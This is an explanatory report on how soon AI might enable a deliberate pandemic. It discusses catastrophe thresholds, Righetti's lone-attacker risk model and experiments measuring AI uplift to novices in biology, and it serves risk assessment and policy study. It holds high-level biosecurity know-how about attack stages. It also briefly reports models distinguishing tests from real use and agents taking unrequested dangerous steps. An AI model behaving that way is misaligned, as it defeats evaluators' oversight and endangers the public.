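# Whether AI could soon cause a pandemic or mass hunger, and the case for slower risk

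## What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as soon

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write computer programs, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some researchers and company executives warn that these abilities could help cause a pandemic, or a collapse in access to food, within a few years. For instance, they fear that someone with little training in biology could use an AI system to help produce a dangerous pathogen, or that attackers could use one to disable the computers that the food supply depends on. Other researchers expect the serious harms of AI to build up over decades, through lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power, and they think societies can manage much of this harm as it arises. These views affect policy, since a government that expects a sudden disaster by 2030 has reason to act differently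 from one that expects a long adjustment.

Dario Amodei makes a prominent case for the first view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he thinks AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away. Such a system could give a malicious person of average ability the skills of a trained virologist, and he sees "a serious risk of a major attack" over a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions.

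Princeton University researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the second view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades because firms and institutions change slowly. Their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, meaning the capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

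The two positions overlap more than these summaries suggest. Amodei also worries about mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also list a sudden increase in what bioterrorists can do among the shocks societies should prepare for.

### Four definitions

A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 100,000 people, unless a study sets its own threshold. "Soon" means between October 2026 and about the end of 2030. Acute harm arrives within days to months of a single triggering event, such as the release of a virus or the failure of a payment network. Gradual harm builds over years from many smaller causes. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes gradual harm as the product of many people's actions and of diffuse changes in society, without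 "any single, acute event". Its examples include falling wages and rising unemployment.

A harm can be acute but far off, like an engineered pandemic in 2045, or gradual but already under way, like a slow loss of income that began last year. Gradual harm is also hard to call an "event". If hunger rises a little each year in many countries, it may kill far more than 100,000 people without a clear date for the catastrophe, and thresholds written for explosions or epidemics can miss it.

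### Why the threshold changes the number

Researchers define catastrophe very differently. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, studied the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts and set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. Bales takes catastrophe to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction and permanent dictatorship. A human-caused epidemic that killed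 500,000 people would meet Williams and colleagues' threshold but, on its death toll alone, none of the others.

The survey by Saeri and colleagues counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion of business and killed nobody would count alongside a pandemic that killed a million people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats 12,000 expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to more than $8 trillion, about eighty times the survey's financial threshold. Another convention for valuing lives would give a different ratio, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the choice of convention. The survey's experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome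 by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, but this doesn't mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to count.

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can depend heavily on the threshold used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports predictions that subject experts made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, the median expert in the same panel gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Readers who see only the 62% and the 1% in headlines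 might mistake one group's answers to different questions for a disagreement between experts.

The 1918 influenza pandemic would not have met the higher of those thresholds, the death of a tenth of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the death toll at 50 to 100 million, out of about 1.8 billion people alive at the time.

Converting a probability from one death-toll threshold to another requires knowing how quickly the chance of an event falls as its death toll grows, and there is no series of past AI disasters from which to estimate this. Two estimates are comparable only when they use the same threshold, period, causes and assumptions about how AI develops.

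### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Specialists in disaster risk usually divide risk into three parts. The hazard is the thing that can do harm. Exposure is the number of people and the amount of property in its path. Vulnerability is how badly it would harm them.

A respiratory virus that passes easily from person to person is an example of a hazard. Exposure to it rises with crowded housing and air travel, and falls when people can afford to stay at home. Vulnerability depends on age, on immunity from earlier infections or vaccines, and on whether the nearest hospital has oxygen and staff. An AI system that helped an attacker would increase the hazard, while a vaccine that scientists developed faster with AI would reduce vulnerability, so a forecast of deaths has to account for both. Righetti estimates that a deliberate release that grew into an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million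 people, with a plausible range from 100,000 to 10 million. Some of that hundredfold range comes from the traits of the virus, and much of the rest presumably comes from the condition of the society it spreads through.

Suppose a cyberattack closes a large grain port for a month. The closure is the hazard, and the places that buy grain through the port are exposed to it. If traders bid up the price elsewhere, people who never ate grain from that port are exposed too. A country's vulnerability depends on how much grain it has stored, whether it can pay for shipments from somewhere else, and how much of their income its people already spend on food. When bread prices rise, a well-off household pays more, but one that already spent most of its income on food may skip meals.

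This division limits what researchers can learn from testing an AI system. If they find that a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, they have learnt something about the hazard but very little about how many people would die. Saeri and colleagues make the related point that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

### Possible, likely, and likely soon

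People who argue about AI disasters often switch between claiming that an event is possible, that it is likely, and that it is likely soon. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

Bales argues only that a catastrophe is possible. He compares his work to the way NASA plans a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring without trying to prove that any of them will happen. Amodei likewise writes that nothing in his essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when further research might show that it was zero all along. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They put the risk of an AI system itself turning against humanity in this category. By contrast,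 history has already shown that a severe pandemic can happen. It is still uncertain whether AI could enable people who could not have caused one before to do so deliberately.

The two sides disagree less about likelihood than one might expect. Amodei speaks of a "serious risk" without giving a number. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider. Suppose the true chance of a major attack by 2030 were 5%. Amodei could fairly call that serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the median, because there would be a 95% chance of no such attack. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much a society should give up to avoid an improbable disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can work out the probability. An insurer can count past car crashes and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules,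 but AI risk has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and they note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whatever the true probability is.

The claim that a disaster is likely soon needs one date for when AI systems become capable enough and another for when somebody uses them to kill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates Amodei's essay to 26 January 2026, so "one or two years" would put the first date between early 2027 and early 2028, though Amodei adds that it could be considerably later. He is even more cautious about the second date, and says he would bet against an attack coming the instant it becomes widely possible. He worries that the opportunity then stays open to a very large number of people for years.

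### Adding up the years

A small yearly risk grows when it is repeated. Call the chance of an event in one year p, and the number of years n. The chance that the event does not happen in a given year is 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk and the years are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all of them without the event is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

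1 − (1 − p)^n

The study by Williams and colleagues provides figures for the formula. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the study drew on 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at working out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong.

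Over five years, a risk of 0.3% a year gives a total risk of 1 − 0.997^5, or about 1.5%, and a risk of 1.5% a year gives 1 − 0.985^5, or about 7.3%. Multiplying by five gives nearly the same totals, 1.5% and 7.5%, but the difference grows with the yearly risk and the number of years. These totals are extrapolations, since the experts answered only for 2028. Five years is also slightly longer than the time left until the end of 2030.

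The assumption of a constant risk is weak because the capabilities behind p keep changing. Most of the participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% estimate was therefore met years early, and a five-year total calculated from 0.3% would have relied on an outdated assumption. Estimates can also fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their figures for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial of AI help.

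When the risk changes from year to year, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding a catastrophe. For example, two years at 0.3% followed by three at 1.5% give a total of about 5.0%. The risks in different years are also unlikely to be independent. A safeguard that fails one year will probably still be weak the next, and a first attack could inspire imitators or push governments into precautions that make a second one harder.

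Uncertainty about p matters more than any of these refinements. Righetti estimates the current yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15%. He raises it to 1.0% for a future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning and nobody adds safeguards. His range for that future is 0.15% to 13%. If the yearly chance stayed constant for five years, the total chance would be about 0.7% at the bottom of the range and about 50% at the top.

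What leading AI systems can do in biology and computer security keeps changing. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also cited companies' own security analyses indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. By June 2026 Anthropic had voluntarily held back a newer model, Mythos. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Measuring such abilities before release has also become harder. Bengio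 and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

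## How AI could make a deliberate pandemic more likely

A deliberate pandemic can happen only if an attacker gets through several stages. They must want to kill on an enormous scale and choose disease as the means. They must know which virus could cause an epidemic and make it in a laboratory, without running out of money or attracting police attention. Once released, the virus must spread from person to person despite quarantines and other public health measures. AI might help with only some of these stages, so its effect on the overall risk depends on which stages have stopped people so far.

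### Why biological attacks have been rare

Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, cites a count of nine deaths from such attacks between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. He also cites a count of 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons. They acquired some in eight of those cases. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

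Biological attacks have stayed extremely rare, even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. One explanation is that the people who would want to carry out an attack are mostly not the people who could. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that studies long-term risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

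The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and the money to pursue biological weapons. By one estimate, it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. It turned to a chemical weapon instead and killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By contrast, the man investigators suspect of the 2001 anthrax letter attacks was a microbiologist.

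AI that spreads laboratory skills more widely will change little if few people have wanted to cause a pandemic, but if skill has been missing, it could enable people who would have attacked long ago had they known how, which is what Amodei fears. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether intent or skill has been missing, because difficulty also discourages people from trying. Righetti notes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance.

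### Righetti's six estimates

Righetti built a simple model to estimate how much AI might add to the risk. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. That is a tenth of this report's threshold for a catastrophe, so some of the epidemics in his results would not count as catastrophes here. The model multiplies six numbers, which he estimated from past cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and a survey of experts and forecasters.

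**Number of potential attackers.** Righetti groups the world's potential attackers by education, counting only those who could afford the equipment. He estimates that there are about 150,000 people with doctorates in hands-on laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and 200 million others.

Righetti estimated that 20% of biologists with doctorates and 1% of science graduates would succeed in making a virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. Experts disagree strongly about this. Some of those he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources.

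How long people persist has a large effect on these shares. Righetti assumes that of the people willing to spend one month on an attack, about a third would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. The survey answers implied that 63% of the successes among science graduates would come from the few who kept going for at least a year. To make a large difference, an AI system would have to bring novices to success within three to six months, because few would continue for longer.

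**How many would get past the practical obstacles.** Someone who can make a virus in a well-run laboratory may still fail to obtain materials, set up their own laboratory, avoid detection or release the virus. Righetti estimates that about two-thirds of the capable biologists and a quarter of the other capable people would overcome these obstacles. (His summary tables label these figures as the share "caught or stopped", but his detailed calculations show that they are the share who succeed.) One of his comparisons is a database of terrorist plots, in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological weapon obtained one. He also takes into account that anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter.

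Righetti thinks the number of people who would try is one of the hardest to estimate. He counts anyone who puts in at least a month of effort, and assumes a yearly rate of 0.3 people per million among the biologists, 0.03 per million among science graduates and 0.01 per million among everyone else. The true rates for the first two groups could plausibly be ten times lower or higher.

Righetti's estimate of 0.03 attempts per million science graduates per year also lies between two comparisons, one of which may be wrong. The first comes from the same kind of database, which lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. From these he derives about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. The second is the rate of plots to assassinate US presidents. His main text gives this as about 0.1 per million people per year, but his appendix gives one per 400 million,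 which is 0.0025 per million. The appendix matches the underlying count of 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults. If the appendix is right, both comparisons fall below his estimate. He does have a reason to go higher than the public record, since the authorities don't publicise every plot. For one toxin, some experts told him that the true number of people with the intent in the United States was more than thirty times the official figure.

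Righetti estimates about a 20% chance that the attack becomes an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus design could cause an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. He says little about the evidence because the details are sensitive. In the survey, answers on whether a suitable design exists clustered at two extremes.

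**How many people would die.** Righetti bases his figure of 2.5 million deaths on natural epidemics because there has never been a deliberate one to learn from. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

The table shows Righetti's central estimates. Figures to the right of an arrow apply to a future in which AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

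| Estimate | Laboratory biologists | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

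Without AI coaching, 20% of the model's 150,000 biologists could make a virus, or 30,000 people. About 20,000 of these would also get past the practical obstacles. At 0.3 attempts per million people, that gives a 0.6% chance of a capable attempt each year. The chance of an epidemic is a fifth of that, or 0.12%. The same calculation for the other two groups adds about 0.04 percentage points. Biologists therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the current risk in the model, even though they are a small minority of the people capable of an attack.

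### What AI would change

Righetti defines three thresholds that a future AI system might cross, each tied to a test that researchers could run.

An AI system would count as a *laboratory coach* if a randomised trial showed that it raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus within three months. In the model, this takes their success rate from 1% to 11%. Righetti also doubles the success rate for biologists, since a system that powerful would probably help them too. He doubles the share of less trained people who would try, because more people may attempt something that looks achievable.

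*Operational coaching* means help with planning and carrying out an attack. The test is whether science graduates with two weeks and an AI system can write a plan that a panel of national security judges gives an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5. Righetti assumes that crossing this threshold would not change the share of people who get past the practical obstacles. He reasons that AI would help people through this stage, but that those who reach it with AI would be less able on average than the few who reach it unaided, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

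The threshold for *virus discovery* is met if a team of experts uses AI to produce a design that most of the judges consider comparable to COVID-19. If so, Righetti raises the estimate of the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and of the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

His results are below, with 90% ranges in brackets. They assume that nobody adds safeguards.

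| Result | No AI coaching | Laboratory and operational coaching | Coaching and virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

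With both kinds of coaching, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are science graduates and others with little inclination to attack. Still, there are so many science graduates that they replace biologists as the largest source of risk, with about 60% of the total.

When Righetti raised only the success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their rate of attempts, to one per million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure a change in the success rate, but it cannot show whether easier methods would tempt more people to try.

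### Why the numbers do not multiply exactly

Multiplying the rounded estimates doesn't quite reproduce Righetti's results. It gives about 124,000 capable people without AI coaching, while he reports 89,000. It also gives 3,750 deaths a year (0.15% of 2.5 million), while he reports 2,000.

Righetti does not explain the difference, but his method may explain it. He gave each estimate a range, had a computer draw a random value from each range and multiply the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. He reports the medians, or middle values, of these runs, but some of his inputs look more like averages. For deaths, he used a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very high values. If 90% of such a curve lies between 100,000 and 10 million, its median is 1 million and its average is about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million he uses.

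An insurer or a finance ministry would normally want to know the average loss, and rare but enormous epidemics pull the average far above the median. If the yearly deaths in the model follow a similar curve, their average would be around four times the 2,000 that Righetti reports.

### How often somebody would try

Yearly probabilities this small are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into waiting times. The chance of an epidemic is the chance of a capable attempt multiplied by the 20% chance that the attempt takes off. Dividing by 20% therefore recovers the chance of an attempt:

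0.15% ÷ 20% = 0.75% a year, or about one attempt in 130 years

1.05% ÷ 20% = 5.25% a year, or about one attempt in 19 years

Righetti's own estimate is a 1% chance of an attempt each year without AI coaching, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. Four out of five attempts would fail to spread, so an epidemic would happen about once every 670 years without coaching and once every 95 years with it.

If intent were ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, capable attempts would come about once in 1,300 years without AI coaching and once in 190 years with it. That lower rate of intent is at the bottom of his range for biologists and science graduates. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.015% to 0.105%. This is still a sevenfold increase, but the risk with coaching would be lower than the 0.15% that Righetti estimates without it. In the model, uncertainty about how many people want to cause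 an epidemic is therefore larger than the effect of AI coaching.

The historical record is only weak evidence for choosing between these cases, because 25 years without a capable attempt would be likely in either. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 83% if the probability of an attempt were 0.75% a year, and 98% if intent were ten times rarer.

These waiting times cover only people who could succeed. If the model's rates of intent applied to everyone in each group, two or three people a year would spend at least a month trying to cause an epidemic, and nearly all would fail. That is far more than the 13 cases recorded in about 30 years. Either most attempts remain hidden, or the model's rate of intent for people without scientific training is too high. An overestimate would matter little without AI coaching, because this group contributes only about 6% of the risk, but it would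 matter more with coaching, which raises the group's share to almost a fifth.

### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records to review the model and make their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with both kinds of coaching, while his own rose from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

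The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which probably drew their answers towards his. They also disagreed far more than one would guess from the medians, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. One reviewer didn't expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought the cost of materials would limit any increase, while a third believed AI could have a stronger effect than others expected. Several doubted that it was useful to estimate practical success separately.

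### What the model leaves out

Righetti suggests that his figures may be a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable, because he studied only one route to disaster. He leaves out states and large terrorist groups, which have more money and expertise than a lone attacker. AI might therefore add less to what they can already do, but they could do more harm with its help. He also leaves out laboratory accidents. He suspects this is one reason the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, who were asked about all human-caused epidemics, gave a higher figure than his.

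The model also excludes non-contagious agents. A US government office estimated in 1993 that one large attack with such an agent could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Righetti thinks such an attack would require industrial-scale production, which well-resourced groups could manage but individuals probably couldn't.

The model also omits cases where AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, act without a human attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. Its greater concern is that an agent with a broad research goal and weak supervision could take dangerous steps nobody requested.

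### Whether AI can design a pandemic virus

Some of the most alarming scenarios involve a virus unlike anything in nature. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, considered whether AI could be used to design a virus from scratch. It also considered the use of AI to design single molecules such as toxins and to make existing pathogens more virulent. The report found that biological AI models had only a limited ability to predict how a virus causes disease and how well it spreads, which limited their use both for designing new viruses and for modifying existing ones to cause an epidemic. These traits depend on many interactions between a virus and its host, and scientists lack enough good data to train reliable models of them.

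After Anthropic disclosed several cases of suspicious biological requests in September 2026, a bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks agreed that AI cannot invent a virus from nothing. The article describes a Stanford University experiment in which a model, trained without data on viruses that infect humans, designed whole viruses by recombining existing ones. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a natural virus.

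The same author argues that an attacker may not need anything so new, because AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. The author adds that the cost is falling as more designs work on the first attempt. In the related task of designing proteins that attach to a target, the success rate rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about one in two in 2025.

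This assessment of modification is more worrying than the National Academies', and the 18 months between them may explain part of the difference. The two claims also differ slightly, because changing one property of a virus in a laboratory does not show that the result would spread through a population. The committee thought AI models predicted that spread poorly.

Righetti's model helps to show how much the dispute matters. Coaching alone, with known viruses, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and virus discovery adds only another quarter of a percentage point, so most of the increase needs no new virus. Virus discovery has a larger effect on deaths, raising them from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. This effect depends on how dangerous the known viruses are. One reviewer left their forecast unchanged because they thought an existing virus already met the standard for virus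 discovery.

The requests that Anthropic disclosed are weak evidence of intent to cause harm. Users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. But the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic described the people involved as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

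Somebody still has to make whatever an AI system designs. According to an article in War on the Rocks, every conceivable route to releasing an AI-designed virus currently requires a trained technician, and automated laboratories are likely to become more common only in the 2030s. Tens of thousands of people already have the necessary manual skills.

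## What experiments show about AI help in biology

Most people do not have the manual skills to make a virus, and the added risk from AI depends heavily on whether it can teach those skills. Researchers study this by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet, and they call the difference in performance "uplift". Most of these studies have taken place at a computer, and in them AI has helped novices a great deal. In the one large laboratory trial, AI made little difference to how many novices finished the work.

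### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates and all with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

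Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety, plus a four-hour introduction to using AI. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to work out which procedures, equipment and materials they needed. Assessors checked whether each sample met the standard for success without knowing which group it came from.

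The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is harmless, cannot reproduce by itself and is simpler to make than some viruses that cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

The table gives the success rates for these tasks and for two others, a warm-up and an extension.

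| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and people with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, and this wider gap was statistically significant.

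People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people had to complete the early steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start tends to carry over into later steps.

### How a 1.4-fold increase can mean no effect

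People with AI succeeded on the trial's main measure about a fifth less often than people without it (5.2% versus 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79). This ratio is fragile because it depends on only nine successes. If two more people with AI had finished, it would have been about 1.2.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a steadier estimate. Using this model, they estimated that the success rate for a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

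Suppose that 10% of novices would succeed at some task without AI. The central estimate implies that 14% would succeed with it, but the range runs from about 7% to 26%. AI could therefore hinder novices, have no effect, or more than double the number who succeed. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they had expected from pilot tests and expert advice.

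The 1.4 figure also calls for some caution. The researchers used this analysis because so few people had finished, and it lets strong results on some tasks raise the estimate for others. For the three core tasks together, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the ratio in the trial was 0.79. Combining the tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps with each to a similar degree. If it helps with growing cells but not with assembling DNA, an average over the tasks does little to predict who would finish all of them.

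The trial's results are more informative in percentage points. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from about 10 points worse to about 7 points better. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, counts an AI system as a "laboratory coach" in his risk model only if it produces a gain of at least 10 points. The mid-2025 models therefore probably did not meet that threshold, at least for novices who had eight weeks instead of the three months he allows.

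### Questions answered at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered many questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds usually did one long task each, either with or without AI.

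Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Unlike the interval from the laboratory trial, this one lies well above 1. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts the underlying accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. Those percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published 4.16 probably includes a statistical adjustment. Much of the evidence comes from the ten people who answered the shorter questions, so it is weaker than the number of answers suggests.

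Although the models in this study had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm as well as for research.

One of the eight sets of tasks was the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and they test practical judgement that textbooks rarely teach. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements, and the person must identify all the true ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

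Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions of the test they took, while novices with AI scored 28% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest AI models by themselves, about level with teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

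The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment can usually take a few days and ask colleagues for help. The test also lists possible answers, so test-takers don't have to notice that something has gone wrong or think of an explanation. Still, the experts could search the internet and got nearly four in five questions wrong, so a model that gets more than half right can supply knowledge that is hard to look up.

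Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI often did worse than the AI alone. The gap between 28% and 55–61% overstates the difference, because the higher scores come from newer models. The novices may have asked vague questions or overruled correct answers. An attacker could avoid part of this loss by copying the model's answers. For written questions, the AI's unaided score may therefore be a better guide than the average novice's score to what a patient attacker could learn. In a laboratory, though, someone still has to carry out the steps.

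### Missing skill or wrong advice

Both studies used models of the same generation, so newer AI cannot explain why novices gained so much more at a computer. One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI changes the risk a great deal if the hard part of making a weapon is finding information, but much less if it is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice.

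Some of the trial's results support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

The results for individual tasks fit the explanation less well. Growing cells depends on this kind of skill, yet 55% of the people with only the internet managed it, many more than the researchers had expected, and the AI group did even better. The AI group had a lower success rate only in assembling DNA, where an important part of the work is done on a computer before the lab work begins.

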